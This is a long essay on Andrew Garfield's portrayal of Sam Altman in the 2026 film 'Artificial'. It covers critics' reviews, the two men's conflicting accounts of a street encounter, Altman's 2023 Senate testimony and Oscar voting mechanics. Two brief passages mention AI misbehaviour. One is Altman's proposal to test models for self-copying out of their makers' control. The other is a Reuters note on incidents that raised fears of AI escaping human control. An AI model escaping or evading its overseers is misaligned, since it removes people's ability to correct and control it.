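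Gohil saw almost the reverse, an Altman who stays remarkably confident even when the company is in trouble and who becomes harder to work out as the film goes on. Yorke doesn't think Altman had much of a facade to begin with. Yorke writes that he is the only one of the film's many grifters whose manner is consistent, and that "he never feigns benevolence".

Yorke's claim is hard to reconcile with the dinner, the hike and the promises of benefits for humanity. It makes more sense if Garfield played Altman as a man with a clear conscience, as he had described him to *Esquire UK*. Some viewers would then think Altman was revealing a character he had hidden, while others would see him as calm throughout.

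### Sun, close-ups and music

Some of the menace comes from Guadagnino and his cinematographer, Malik Hassan Sayeed. The A.V. Club describes bright California sun repeatedly streaming into the frame, making the characters, mostly Altman, squint or shield their eyes. Castillo reads the light as an attempt to expose the backroom deals and coaxing behind OpenAI's rise.

The squint also narrows the eyes that Adams found so expressive, and it can pass for a smile, so Altman looks friendly but gives little away. This suits a character whom Gohil and Bautista both found hard to read. Guadagnino's close-up of Altman's hand during the embrace has a similar effect, drawing attention to what Altman is doing while Sutskever is thinking about how welcome he feels.

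Damon Albarn's music may add to the threat too. Castillo compares it to a funeral dirge and says it makes the characters seem to be sitting on a bomb. Garfield can therefore play a recruitment scene as purely friendly, because the music supplies the warning. Bautista hears more variety in the score, from the early promise of the technology to dread.

Critics disagree more about Guadagnino's editing. The A.V. Club likes the sharp cuts and the shots in which people move at different speeds. Mann loved a slow-motion celebration with beer but thought the cuts between angles weakened it and would have preferred a single unbroken shot. Artemyeva complains that the direction overwhelms the story, as it did in *After the Hunt*. That is a risk for Garfield, whose acting is most effective in small details.

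### A villain, a leader or a monster

The A.V. Club gave the film a B and offered the plainest reading of Altman, saying Garfield plays him as "a manipulative Bond villain". The comparison suits the scale of Altman's ambition and the bunker Adams mentions. It fits his manner less well, because Castillo also describes an enthusiastic hiker and "hypeman", and Bond villains rarely get their way through charm.

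*The Hollywood Reporter*, quoted by mxdwn Movies, is harsher about the character. It describes him as a wholly dishonest man who tells people how much he likes them and then betrays them, and calls him a "flamboyant cipher to a sometimes-cartoonish degree". mxdwn Movies presents the passage as praise, which seems generous because "cipher" and "cartoonish" can both be complaints, although the article adds that Garfield is after "a different kind of spiritual truth".

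Cheshire, at RogerEbert.com, gives Altman more credit, calling him "a gifted leader and a quasi-sociopath". This reading explains the plot best, because employees would be unlikely to revolt on behalf of a man who had only tricks. Cheshire asks whether anyone should want the planet's future in Altman's hands, a question that matters only if Altman is good at his job.

Yorke, at PopMatters, calls *Artificial* "a straight-faced horror film", with a diabolical and "never-better" Garfield. Adams thinks the film balances horror and comedy. Magidson (2026), in *NYFF Film Review*, found it both funny and terrifying, and blamed the terror on the characters' irresponsibility. Zacharek (2026), in the *TIME* review *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found Guadagnino's portrait of Altman and OpenAI despairing but also exhilarating. Yorke saw some comedy too, calling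 Barinholtz "hysterical", so the critics differ partly in emphasis.

None of these critics takes Altman's side. Artemyeva comes closest to a sympathetic reading, because she sees him as a convincing, complex and flawed human being in a film that otherwise lacks them. Wales is furthest from one. She thinks the film concentrates on Altman and Sutskever and neglects everyone else, and that even these two portraits "aren't that deep".

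### Whether they disagree about the acting or the script

Most of this disagreement is about the script. Critics' opinions of the film do not predict their opinions of Garfield. Artemyeva dislikes the film but thinks his performance "somewhat glues the film together". Cheshire thinks the film may be Guadagnino's best work, yet ranks another actor above Garfield. Wales considers the treatment of Altman shallow and unfair but admires the physical detail of the performance. This suggests that critics were not simply rewarding Garfield for attacking a man they distrust, since those who found the attack crude should then have liked him less.

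Artemyeva raises a version of that suspicion about the film as a whole. She predicted that *Artificial* would win nearly universal praise because of its target, since almost everyone agrees that AI could do terrible harm. Her point is fair, as some of the warmest reviews do read partly as attacks on Silicon Valley. Adams calls Altman and Musk "sociopathic chuds" before discussing Garfield's performance. Artemyeva's own praise for Garfield is some of the best evidence for the performance because she doesn't share that enthusiasm for the film.

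She also separates the actor's work from the writer's more carefully than the other critics do. She thinks the script leaves Altman as one more obscure figure, and that Garfield grounds him. She gives some credit to the real Altman, whose public life supplies material the script lacks. If she is right, the months Garfield spent with the recordings helped his performance.

Critics disagree about whether Altman's opacity in the film is a flaw. Bautista and Gohil both say they couldn't fully understand him. Gohil considers this the best thing about the performance, and Bautista doesn't seem to mind it. Wales and the *Hollywood Reporter* article describe something similar as a lack of depth or as blankness. They may all have seen the same thing. Rich left Altman's motives open, Garfield declined to spell them out, and viewers had to decide whether the result was mystery or an omission.

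Critics' one real disagreement about the acting is over how broad it is. Gohil admires tiny details and Artemyeva finds Garfield grounded, while Cheshire places him partway toward caricature and *The Hollywood Reporter* places him closer to it. The breadth probably varies by scene, since leading a campfire chant calls for a bigger performance than murmuring across a table, and critics may remember one or the other. Still, Cheshire and *The Hollywood Reporter* both viewed the film favorably, so their sense that Garfield sometimes overdoes it deserves weight.

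### Garfield against Borisov

Cheshire pictures the cast as a semicircle. Borisov's Sutskever is at one end, the most realistic performance in the film and the one Cheshire predicts critics will rightly praise most. Barinholtz is at the other end, playing Musk so broadly that it almost doesn't work. Garfield is between them and draws on both styles.

This is a serious reservation about Garfield, though Cheshire says nothing bad about him. It implies that Garfield's performance, the film's most famous, is not its best, and that his mixture of styles is less of an achievement than Borisov's realism. The A.V. Club leans the same way. Castillo says the heart of the film belongs to Sutskever, and that Borisov keeps a kind of innocence that gives the part more depth than his face first suggests. Gohil admires how Borisov shows Sutskever caught between his fear of the technology and his loyalty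 to the people around him. Wales says Borisov's late scenes have a "what have I done?" quality that recalls *Oppenheimer*.

Others prefer Garfield. Yorke calls Borisov fantastic but says that he "and especially Garfield" give the film their all. Artemyeva rates Garfield clearly higher but blames the writing for the difference. She says Borisov plays a milder Sheldon Cooper, the tactless physicist from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, early on and later has only an abstract idealism to play. Bautista also concedes that Borisov's Sutskever is an awkward-nerd stereotype. The critics who compare the two actors directly are split, so Cheshire's prediction that Borisov would get the most praise has not clearly come true.

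The roles explain some of the split. Sutskever can't lie, so everything Borisov shows is what the character feels, and viewers can follow his growing horror. Altman is nearly always performing for someone, which means Garfield has to play a man who is acting. Audiences tend to find that kind of work more dazzling but less moving. Critics who want to be moved will favor Borisov, whatever they think of Garfield's skill.

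Barinholtz's performance as Musk also affects how Garfield's comes across. Mann and Gohil were delighted by it, but Wales thought the caricature was the film's biggest weakness, and Artemyeva found it jarring, a slip into the style of *Saturday Night Live*. Altman can seem subtle and dangerous next to this Musk, but the caricature also lowers the stakes of their scenes together, because it is hard to fear Altman when his closest ally is played for laughs.

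### Reservations about the film

*Artificial* runs for two hours and twenty minutes, and critics disagree about its first half. Gohil thought it took too long to get going and that several scenes needed tightening. Wales couldn't follow much of the technical talk there, called it a potted history of Sutskever's career, and wanted more of the events of 2023. Mann loved the first half, which opens with what he calls a "peerless" performance by Mark Rylance. But he says in his title that the film goes for the jugular and misses, and he concludes that Guadagnino "didn't quite nail it".

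Altman is absent from the opening and dominates the end, so Gohil's complaint is mostly not a criticism of Garfield, since Gohil finds that the film improves as Altman takes over. Mann prefers the first half, which is less favorable to Garfield. That preference suggests that the story of two scientists in a laboratory may be more engaging than the fight for control of a company, however well Garfield plays the fight.

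Two critics also object to the writing. Yorke finds the story of dangerous men chasing power overfamiliar in 2026, and thinks audiences have seen too many scenes like the one that establishes Sutskever's genius. Artemyeva's complaint is more fundamental. She says the film presents AI as dangerous because of the moral failures of the people who make it, but contains very few real human interactions and makes clever people stupid to keep its message clear. Gohil, who thought the friendship between Altman and Sutskever was the best thing in the film, would disagree. Both critics still find the film's value in the scenes where Garfield persuades someone to trust him.

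The most recent review, published in *Film Review* on November 21, is also mixed. Duffy (2026) thought the film was powerful but left an unpleasant feeling.

### "The Social Network" and "The Wolf of Wall Street"

Nearly everyone compares *Artificial* with *The Social Network*, but in different ways. Yorke compares their subjects, saying that neither film is really about its product and that both draw their tension from the relationships behind a business. Mann calls the new film a *Social Network* for the 2020s. Artemyeva thinks Guadagnino and Rich were trying to make such a film but made something closer to Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning*, which she found equally angry at corporations and equally careless about its characters.

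Ryan rejects the comparison because the two films treat their leads differently. He thinks Fincher almost revered Zuckerberg, who was human though not good, focused to a fault and hurt by people who looked down on him. Jesse Eisenberg could play that hurt from the first scene, in which Zuckerberg's girlfriend leaves him. No critic mentions a comparable scene for Altman. Garfield has to hold the audience's interest without one, which may be why reviewers write so much about his smile and walk and so little about what his Altman feels.

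"Artificial" most closely parallels "The Social Network" in its confrontation scene, where Garfield again plays a man facing the friend who helped push him out of a company. Saverin smashes Zuckerberg's laptop, threatens to sue and has to leave, while Altman gets the company back. Garfield won sympathy for Saverin by showing his hurt openly, but in the later confrontation critics noticed Altman's power.

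Ryan prefers to compare *Artificial* to *The Wolf of Wall Street*, Martin Scorsese's 2013 film about the crooked stockbroker Jordan Belfort. He writes that both put a "dirtbag party boy" in charge, Belfort of a Long Island brokerage and Altman of the future of humanity. The comparison suits the parties, chanting and salesmanship better than one to *The Social Network* does. It fits Altman less well, because Belfort openly wants money and pleasure, whereas Bautista couldn't make out what Altman wants.

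Garfield's charm could make Altman too appealing, since Bautista left the film feeling the urge to believe in him. Ryan has mixed feelings about Scorsese's *The Wolf of Wall Street* because it spends so long on the fun that its crooks can look enviable. The real Belfort appeared in that film, and Leonardo DiCaprio, who played him, made an advertisement for him. But Altman had no part in making *Artificial*, and the parties that Adams describes sound too silly to envy. Ryan has also come to think that Scorsese's film may be stronger for showing that such people get away with it, and *Artificial* ends with Altman back in his job.

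### New York, London and the scores

The London reviews were no warmer than the New York ones. Wales and Mann gave the film four stars out of five after the London Film Festival, and Gohil and Yorke were very positive about Garfield. The New York reviews range more widely. Bautista, who gave five stars, and Cheshire, who wrote "Brilliant. And scary", were as enthusiastic as any critic in London, while The A.V. Club was cooler, giving a B, and Artemyeva's review is the most critical.

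In London, Gohil and Wales praised Garfield's walk, while the New York critics had more to say about his smile, his eyes and his hold over people. With so few reviews, this difference could easily be chance. The occasions were similar, since Screen Daily reported that Guadagnino and members of the cast planned to attend in New York and that the festival expected them again for the London gala. Audiences tend to be friendly when the stars are in the room, and neither audience is a good guide to how the public will react at Christmas.

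On October 6, the day after the world premiere, Rotten Tomatoes' *Artificial (2026)* showed a score of 92% from 12 reviews. The score is the share of reviews that are favorable, so 11 of the 12 were favorable, and one more unfavorable review would have lowered it to 85%. It doesn't measure enthusiasm, because a mild recommendation counts as much as a rave. It also predates the London screening and Artemyeva's review.

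Above all, the 92% is a rating of the film, not of Garfield's performance. Artemyeva admires him, yet her review counts against the film, and a critic who disliked him could still count toward the 92%. The reviews themselves are better evidence of what critics thought of him. Nicolas Rapold's review in the *Financial Times*, one of those first 12, gave the film four stars out of five and credited part of its grip to the "strange potency of its lead performances", which include Borisov's as well as Garfield's.

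## What Garfield and Altman have said about each other

Most of what Garfield and Altman have said about each other dates from one week in October 2026. Altman's interview with *Vanity Fair* made the news on Monday, October 5, the day of the world premiere, and Garfield answered questions about it right after the screening. Both men were polite, but their accounts differ on whether they have ever seen each other in person.

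### Garfield in New York

Garfield told the premiere audience that playing a living person was a "heavy responsibility". The News International's *Andrew Garfield reveals how he felt playing OpenAI CEO in 'Artificial'* (2026) also quotes him as feeling "a tremendous amount of compassion" for what that must be like. But he thought there was "maybe" a deeper responsibility to question the people who hold power and data. He continued to rank this second responsibility above the first for the rest of the month.

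Garfield also said his opinion of Altman had changed. According to *Artificial star Andrew Garfield tells what he really thinks about Sam Altman*, he had admired Altman's first testimony to Congress and then learned more. He came no closer to criticizing Altman personally that evening, and he made no specific accusation. The film takes its audience through a similar change. If Garfield's own opinion changed during his months of research, he would have known which of Altman's qualities had impressed him.

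Garfield spoke to *Variety* at the same festival, according to The News International's *Andrew Garfield turned against ChatGPT after playing Sam Altman* (2026). By then he had heard that Altman liked his walk, which AsiaOne quotes him calling "a very generous thing for him to say". Garfield, 43, thought it must be surreal for Altman, 41, "a young man, as he is", to know that a film depicts a version of him. He said that in Altman's place "I'd personally feel really vulnerable and probably angry", but that Altman seemed "very chill about it". He then returned to the subject of power, citing Guadagnino's view that filmmakers have a duty to interrogate the people who hold it.

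Garfield made his most substantive criticism of the month in the *Variety* interview. He said the people encouraging everyone to use AI "don't exactly know its capacities themselves", which he found "a little irresponsible". He had been using ChatGPT almost daily himself. His criticism must include Altman, who has promoted AI more visibly than almost anyone, but Garfield directed it at the whole industry and presented it as a personal feeling. AI companies would concede much of it, since they often discover what a model can do only after training it.

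Garfield told *Variety* that he didn't expect AI to make actors useless, because actors "have to hold the soul of humanity". He had used the same phrase more angrily in August, when he told *Esquire UK* that AI was doing a "hell of a lot of damage to the soul of humanity", as The Playlist reported.

Garfield told *The Hollywood Reporter* that he wanted as many people as possible to see the film because "we have a responsibility to ourselves to look at who's turning the wheel". AsiaOne's *Sam Altman found it 'really weird' seeing Andrew Garfield portray him* (2026) quotes this alongside Altman's comments. As in New York, Garfield was talking about a group of people with power and didn't name Altman.

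### What Altman told the Senate in May 2023

Garfield presumably meant the hearing of May 16, 2023, when Altman first testified to Congress. Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry. ChatGPT had been out for less than six months, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November.

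Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI systems above a certain capability level and could revoke those licenses. Developers would have to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves out of their makers' control, and independent auditors would check the results. He wanted the rules to spare smaller companies and open-source researchers. Among nearer dangers, he especially worried about models that could persuade and mislead voters one by one.

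Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency, and Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance, held no equity in OpenAI and did the work because he loved it.

Altman's Senate testimony went over well. Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't remember large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Marcus told the subcommittee that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him. Garfield's admiration was therefore a common reaction, shared even by Marcus, a professional skeptic.

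People who kept following Altman had reasons to reconsider their impression of him. A month after the hearing, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. In 2024 Marcus wrote in *The Guardian* that Altman's answer about equity had been incomplete, because he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous", which is hard to reconcile with his proposal for a licensing agency two years earlier.

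None of this proves that Altman was insincere in 2023. The indirect stake was small, and he may have changed his mind about licensing as competition with China became a larger concern in Washington. AsiaOne reports that, in an interview published the week of the New York premiere, he still said powerful AI needed external governance as well as companies' own safeguards. But someone who admired the testimony could understandably feel less sure of it later, and Garfield may have had some of these facts in mind.

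### Garfield in London

At the London premiere on October 11, Garfield told Reuters that "pure curiosity and fear" had drawn him to the part. He said he wanted to understand, as deeply as possible, the people taking the world into its next phase.

Garfield was more complimentary about technology leaders than he had been in New York. He said the people at the top of these companies must have courage, imagination and resilience to withstand so much criticism and scrutiny. But he immediately added that the scrutiny was important, because the public has to know who holds power and who is "creating our new world". He didn't suggest that the leaders had used their power well.

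Garfield said of Altman, "I don't know Sam", and expressed compassion for someone nearly his own age who has a film made about him. He said the character is "not him" but "an idea of what this story is and his part in it". OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked for comment.

Reuters noted that the film was arriving amid growing alarm, after recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic raised fears that AI systems could escape human control. Garfield does not mention the incidents in the remarks Reuters quotes.

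### Compassion for Altman, suspicion of his power

These statements mostly fit together. Garfield feels compassion for Altman as someone who has to watch a film being made about him, and he is suspicious of how much Altman controls. He can hold both views without deciding whether Altman misled OpenAI's board, and he took no position on that in the October interviews. He could have, since Toner's accusations had been public for more than two years and *The New Yorker* had described Sutskever's dossier in April.

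Garfield's caution is consistent with his repeated statement that he doesn't know Altman. It is also prudent, because talking about power in general carries fewer legal and personal risks for an actor promoting a film about a living billionaire. Outsiders can't tell how much of his restraint comes from principle rather than prudence.

Garfield is less convincing about the film's purpose. He says that the character isn't Altman, but also that people should see the film to learn who is in power. An audience can't learn much about the real Altman from a character who is only an idea. To help people judge Altman's power, the character has to resemble him in more than his walk, and Garfield then shares some responsibility for whether the resemblance is fair. Calling the performance an interpretation doesn't fully resolve this, because an interpretation can also mislead people about its subject.

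Garfield's compassion is also in tension with the finished film. In September he hoped that *Artificial* wouldn't make anyone a villain, but in October critics compared his Altman to a Bond villain and called him diabolical. Garfield doesn't control how Guadagnino edits a scene or how reviewers describe it. He seems to understand that the film could hurt, since he expects he would be angry in Altman's place.

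Garfield's tone has also softened since the summer. After the *Esquire UK* interview in August, he joked on the SmartLess podcast that Altman had "probably hacked my phone" and was watching his every move, according to PinkNews. By October he had received good reviews and a compliment from Altman, which may have contributed to the change.

Garfield told *GQ* in November that he didn't mind if people associated him with Altman for years. "It's fine by me," he said, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Unlike Jesse Eisenberg, Andrew Garfield isn't worried*. Eisenberg has found it tiresome to still be linked with Zuckerberg 16 years after *The Social Network*, and he declined to play him again in *The Social Reckoning*. Garfield is better known as Spider-Man, and he predicted that his obituary would begin with the words "Erstwhile Spider-Man".

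### What Altman thought of the trailer

Altman was judging the film by its trailer when he spoke to *Vanity Fair*. Asked about Garfield's portrayal, he said, "He did walk like me." He added that Garfield had "nailed your kind of quirky mannerisms or whatever", based on seeing Garfield at work in the street outside his home.

One of Altman's brothers also approved of the walk, according to The A.V. Club. He may be a better judge than Altman, because people rarely see themselves walk. The two Altmans' approval, along with that of the critics who singled out the walk, leaves little doubt that Garfield got this part of the imitation right.

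In the published excerpts, however, Altman praises only the imitation. He doesn't mention the charm, ambition or clear conscience that Garfield gave the character, the parts of the interpretation that most critics wrote about. A two-minute trailer might not have shown him enough to judge these, and he had no obvious reason to discuss whether he came across as a convincing manipulator.

Altman objected to the scene in which his character enters a room full of guns. "There's no bunker with firearms on the wall," he said, as Stern reports. In the same answer he acknowledged having a "survivalist mindset" and a ranch that can operate off the grid. He denied having the armory shown in the trailer, but that doesn't contradict his 2016 statement to *The New Yorker* that his emergency supplies included guns.

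He expected the rest of the film to be inaccurate too, except for the walk. This didn't bother him because, he said, "I don't think they're going for accuracy." He said *Artificial* might be good as a movie, but predicted, "It will not be good as an accurate depiction."

Altman was making a prediction from a short trailer, and the one scene he is known to have checked was unusually easy to fault. The first critics to see the whole film were more mixed. *The Hollywood Reporter* found it notably faithful, while Wales thought it treated Altman unfairly. AsiaOne overstated Altman's comments when it wrote that he had questioned the accuracy of the finished film, since he was describing what the trailer led him to expect.

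Altman's relaxed attitude also serves him well. If the film was never meant to be accurate, he doesn't have to answer it point by point. A public complaint would only have brought it more attention. He was just as calm when he denied any part in Amazon's decision to drop it. But he may mean what he says, since he has lived with far more damaging claims than the film's fictional gun room, some of them from former members of his own board.

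Garfield and Altman nearly agree about the film's accuracy. Garfield says the character isn't Altman, and Altman says the film won't depict him accurately.

### Did they wave at each other?

The disagreement is about one morning during the San Francisco shoot in the summer of 2025. Altman told *Vanity Fair* that he had ignored notices on his street about some filming. When he walked out to get coffee, he found cameras and "a guy dressed exactly like me with my same backpack", who also walked like him. Before he worked out what was going on, Altman felt he was in "some weird glitch of the simulation", a reference to the idea that the world might be a computer program. "We waved and went on," he said. They didn't speak, and he never saw Garfield again.

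Garfield first denied this on October 5, in the question-and-answer session after the New York premiere. "If that happened, I must have blacked out," he said, according to Stern. He confirmed that the crew had filmed outside Altman's home but said, "We didn't see him at all that day we were shooting." His denial came on the same day that the story made the news, although several accounts suggest that the dispute began in November. He had already told SmartLess in September that the two had never met.

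Garfield's denial became widely known on November 4, when *GQ* published its interview with him. *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Story About Meeting on 'Artificial' Set* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I've never waved at Sam." Garfield also told *GQ* that he had replayed Altman's interview several times because it confused him. The crew had heard that Altman wasn't home, and Garfield thought he had seen one of Altman's security guards. He suggested that Altman "maybe mistook someone else for me".

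The Express Tribune's *Andrew Garfield denies meeting Sam Altman during ‘Artificial’ filming despite CEO’s claims* (2026) reported OpenAI's position that Altman was home while the crew filmed outside, and a company representative told *GQ* that he did wave at Garfield. These statements confirm that Altman hasn't withdrawn his story, but they add little independent evidence, because the representative probably got the account from him.

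*Vanity Fair* asked Garfield about it again on November 19. The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield and Sam Altman can't agree on whether they've met* quotes him as saying that he had been "*really* looking out for him" that day, checking the windows of the house and every tinted car window. "No, I didn't see him," he said. "I wish I had." This makes it less likely that Garfield saw Altman and forgot, but he could still have missed him. Altman says he was on foot in the street, and Garfield was concentrating on the house, the cars and his scene.

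Monica Barbaro went further than Garfield, telling *Vanity Fair* that she questioned whether Altman had been there at all and that the story "feels textbook to me". The A.V. Club took this as a reference to his reputation for deception. That reputation is a reason to want confirmation of what Altman says, but it isn't evidence about what happened that morning. Barbaro herself said, "we don't know if that's true."

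Some headlines were harsher than anything Garfield had said. Two days after the *GQ* interview appeared, Landymore (2026) published *Andrew Garfield Says Sam Altman Straight Up Lied About Meeting Him*. Garfield, as quoted, described confusion and a possible case of mistaken identity, and he hasn't accused Altman of making the story up.

The only evidence from the time of the shoot doesn't settle the matter. Pinkvilla's *Andrew Garfield Turns into Sam Altman As He Films For Artificial* describes videos of Garfield outside the house, talking on a phone in gray slacks and a blazer, but doesn't mention a wave. It also quotes an internet user who asked crew members whether Altman knew about the filming and said they "basically said 'he does now'". That could mean Altman had just come across them, which would support his version, or that he had found out some other way, since a film crew outside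 his house would be hard to keep secret. The remark is also third-hand, and the crew may have been joking.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Altman first told *Vanity Fair* that "we waved", but later in the interview he said only that he had waved at Garfield "that one time". He could have waved without Garfield noticing. Or he could have waved at someone else in costume, as Garfield suggests, since productions often use stand-ins. A stand-in would be less likely to have Altman's walk, though, which is what startled him. Both men are describing a few seconds from more than a year earlier, and Altman may have later seen the videos, which spread widely online and could have influenced his memory.

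Neither has an obvious reason to lie about it. The story makes Altman look relaxed about the film, but he could have given that impression without inventing a meeting. Garfield had said in August that he would be excited to talk to Altman, so admitting to a wave would have done him no harm. By November 19 neither man had changed his account. Unused footage or the crew's records from that day might show who was in the street, but nobody involved has released any.

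## How Best Actor nominees are chosen and how Neon is campaigning

Garfield is in the race for Best Supporting Actor, not Best Actor. Cierro (2026), in *Andrew Garfield pode finalmente vencer o Oscar com filme sobre a IA*, already listed him in that category on October 6, the day after the world premiere, and forecasters still did in late November. The category affects whom he competes against, but the same members choose the nominees for both awards on the same kind of ballot.

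### Qualifying for the 2027 Oscars

To be eligible, a feature needs a qualifying theatrical release between January 1 and December 31, 2026, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). That announcement mainly lists changes, but the previous year's full rules (Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, 2025) define the release as at least seven consecutive days in one commercial theater, with paid admission and three screenings a day, one of them in the evening. The theater must be in or around Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco, Chicago, Dallas-Fort Worth or Atlanta. Earlier festival screenings don't count as a qualifying release, but they don't disqualify a film either. A film that first appears on television or a streaming service can't compete.

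*Artificial* opens on December 25, so a seven-day run would end on December 31. Under the 2025 rules the run only had to begin by that date, which would leave Neon a few days to spare. The deadline for entry forms was November 12. If last year's procedure still applies, Neon also had to supply a document from the theater confirming that the run would meet the requirements.

Two of the rule changes for 2026 concern acting. Actors can now earn more than one nomination in the same category, and a role is eligible only if it appears in the film's legal billing and is "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". The second rule doesn't threaten Garfield's eligibility, but it suggests that many of the actors who will vote on his performance have opinions about the AI industry.

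### How the actors branch counts its votes

Only the actors branch chooses the acting nominees. The Academy sends its members a list of eligible films, with up to ten actors and ten actresses from each. The previous year's list had 317 films, according to the Academy's *317 Feature Films in Contention for 98th Academy Awards*, so it could have included more than 3,000 male performances. No voter can see them all, so much of the purpose of an awards campaign is to get voters to watch a performance.

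Each member ranks up to five performances in each category. According to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Voting*, members vote by secret online ballot, and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers counts the votes. The Academy's 2025 rules call for a preferential count and mention a "required number of votes", but they don't give a formula. Journalists who cover the Oscars have long described a quota equal to the number of ballots divided by one more than the number of places, rounded down, plus one. The changes announced for 2026 don't affect this.

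With 1,200 ballots and five places, the quota is 1,200 ÷ 6 + 1 = 201. At most five performances can reach it, because six would need 1,206 votes.

Suppose those 1,200 voters divide their first choices among seven invented performances, A to G. E appears on only 220 ballots, but 180 of them rank it first. G appears on 800 ballots, usually in second or third place, and only 90 rank it first.

| Performance | First choices | After A's surplus moves | After G drops out |
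|---|---|---|---|
| A | 268 | 201 | 201 |
| B | 201 | 201 | 201 |
| C | 185 | 201 | 201 |
| D | 170 | 185 | 235 |
| E | 180 | 180 | 205 |
| F | 106 | 117 | 157 |
| G | 90 | 115 | out |

A and B reach the quota of 201 at once. A has 268 votes, 67 more than needed. That surplus is a quarter of A's total, so in a standard transferable count each of A's ballots passes to its second choice at a quarter of its value. G is second on 100 of those ballots and gains 25 votes. C is second on 64 and gains 16, which brings C to exactly 201. The rest of the surplus goes to D and F.

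No other performance has a surplus, so G, in last place with 115 votes, drops out. The accountants move each of G's ballots to its next choice still in the running, which gives 50 votes to D, 40 to F and 25 to E. D and E pass 201, and the five places are full.

If voters had ticked five names without ranking them, G would have beaten E by 800 to 220. But a lower choice counts only if the performance above it is eliminated or has more votes than it needs. Most of G's admirers had put B, C, D or E first, and those ballots stayed with their first choices.

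A performance that divides opinion can therefore do well. An actor who shares Cheshire's view that Garfield leans toward caricature can't vote against him, only leave him off the ballot, which hurts him no more than a voter who mildly likes the performance and would rank it sixth. Garfield needs about a sixth of the branch to think his was the best supporting performance of the year, or somewhat fewer if he is also the second choice on ballots transferred from other contenders.

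Andrea Riseborough's 2023 Best Actress nomination for *To Leslie* may be the best-known recent example of what a committed minority can do. *Racial scandal hits the Oscars* (Coyle, 2023), published while the Academy was reviewing the campaign, reported that the film had earned about $27,000 and that famous colleagues such as Kate Winslet and Gwyneth Paltrow had championed her. The Academy let the nomination stand, but it doesn't publish vote totals, so we can't know how many voters ranked her first.

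### The final vote and the dates

The branch votes from January 11 to January 15, 2027, and the Academy announces the nominees on January 21. Final voting runs from February 25 to March 4, and the ceremony is on March 14, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *The Academy and ABC Announce Show Dates for 99th and 100th Oscars* (2026). Some categories, including music and cinematography but not acting, have an earlier round that opens on December 7 and produces shortlists on December 15. The film's first Oscar news could therefore be a place on a shortlist for Damon Albarn's score or Malik Hassan Sayeed's cinematography.

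The Academy has more than 11,000 members, and all who are eligible can vote for the acting winners in the final round. Since the previous season, they have had to watch all the nominated films in a category before voting in it, under a rule announced in the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*. Each member picks one nominee, and the nominee with the most votes wins, so slightly more than a fifth of the vote could be enough in a close five-way contest.

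### Leading or supporting

A distributor can only recommend a category. Each member of the branch decides whether a role is leading or supporting, and any performance is eligible for either.

Kate Winslet's distributor campaigned for her as a supporting actress in *The Reader* (2008), but voters moved her to the leading category, where she won. In 2021 Warner Bros. campaigned for LaKeith Stanfield as the lead of *Judas and the Black Messiah*, but the actors branch nominated him as a supporting actor alongside his co-star Daniel Kaluuya. At the 1945 ceremony, according to LatestLY, Barry Fitzgerald had nominations in both categories for the same role in *Going My Way*. The Academy then changed its rules to prevent a repeat.

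Under the current system, the accountants count the lead and supporting categories at the same time, and a performance goes into the first one where it reaches the required number of votes. Votes in one category don't count in the other. If 150 members made Garfield their first choice for supporting actor and 100 others made him their first choice for lead, he would be short of the required 201 in both and would need transferred votes to be nominated.

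That is a risk for Garfield because Altman could count as either a lead or a supporting character. He enters late, which favors supporting, but he dominates the ending, and Garfield is the film's biggest star. Forecasts and advertisements have been listing him as supporting, though, and most voters probably follow them. If they do, Garfield has an advantage because his part is much larger than most supporting roles.

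Borisov's category is less clear. Most reviewers treat Sutskever as the protagonist, so Borisov is the natural candidate for Best Actor, and entering the two men in different categories would let Neon seek a nomination for each. In 2021, Searchlight Pictures similarly campaigned for Garfield as a supporting actor in *The Eyes of Tammy Faye* "to avoid splitting votes", according to a report carried by IMDb, while Jessica Chastain ran as the lead. Chastain won Best Actress, but Garfield wasn't nominated for that film.

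Garfield and Borisov would compete directly only if voters put them in the same category. A member who loved both performances would then have to rank one above the other. If 260 members ranked one of the two first and split evenly, each actor would have 130 votes, well below the 201 needed for a nomination. But if Borisov were then eliminated and 100 of his supporters had ranked Garfield second, Garfield would rise to 230 and be nominated. Ranked ballots therefore limit the harm from vote splitting in January. The final vote has no such protection, because a vote for one co-star can't transfer to the other, although Kaluuya won in 2021 with Stanfield on the same ballot.

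### Neon's campaign

Neon presented *Artificial* as an awards film from the day it bought the rights. Screen Daily quoted the company as saying, "Artificial will compete in this year's Oscar race." In the headline of its press release, reproduced in Celluloid Junkie's *Neon Secures Worldwide Rights to Luca Guadagnino’s Highly Anticipated “Artificial”* (2026), Neon called Garfield, Barbaro, Rylance and Borisov "Academy Award Nominees", although Rylance has won an Academy Award.

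The festival announced the New York premiere on September 1, and a week later Neon released the first trailer and the Christmas date, which Screen Daily called an "awards-qualifying slot". New York was a slightly unusual choice. Cheshire notes that the festival wasn't known for world premieres until 2025, when A24 unveiled Josh Safdie's *Marty Supreme* there as a surprise. That film was an encouraging model for Neon. It too opened on Christmas Day, and it took nearly $200 million worldwide and earned Timothée Chalamet a Best Actor nomination.

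Neon's films have also earned Oscar nominations for their actors. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Nominations by Category* (2026) lists Wagner Moura alongside Chalamet as a Best Actor nominee, for Neon's *The Secret Agent*. Borisov was nominated for Best Supporting Actor for Neon's *Anora*.

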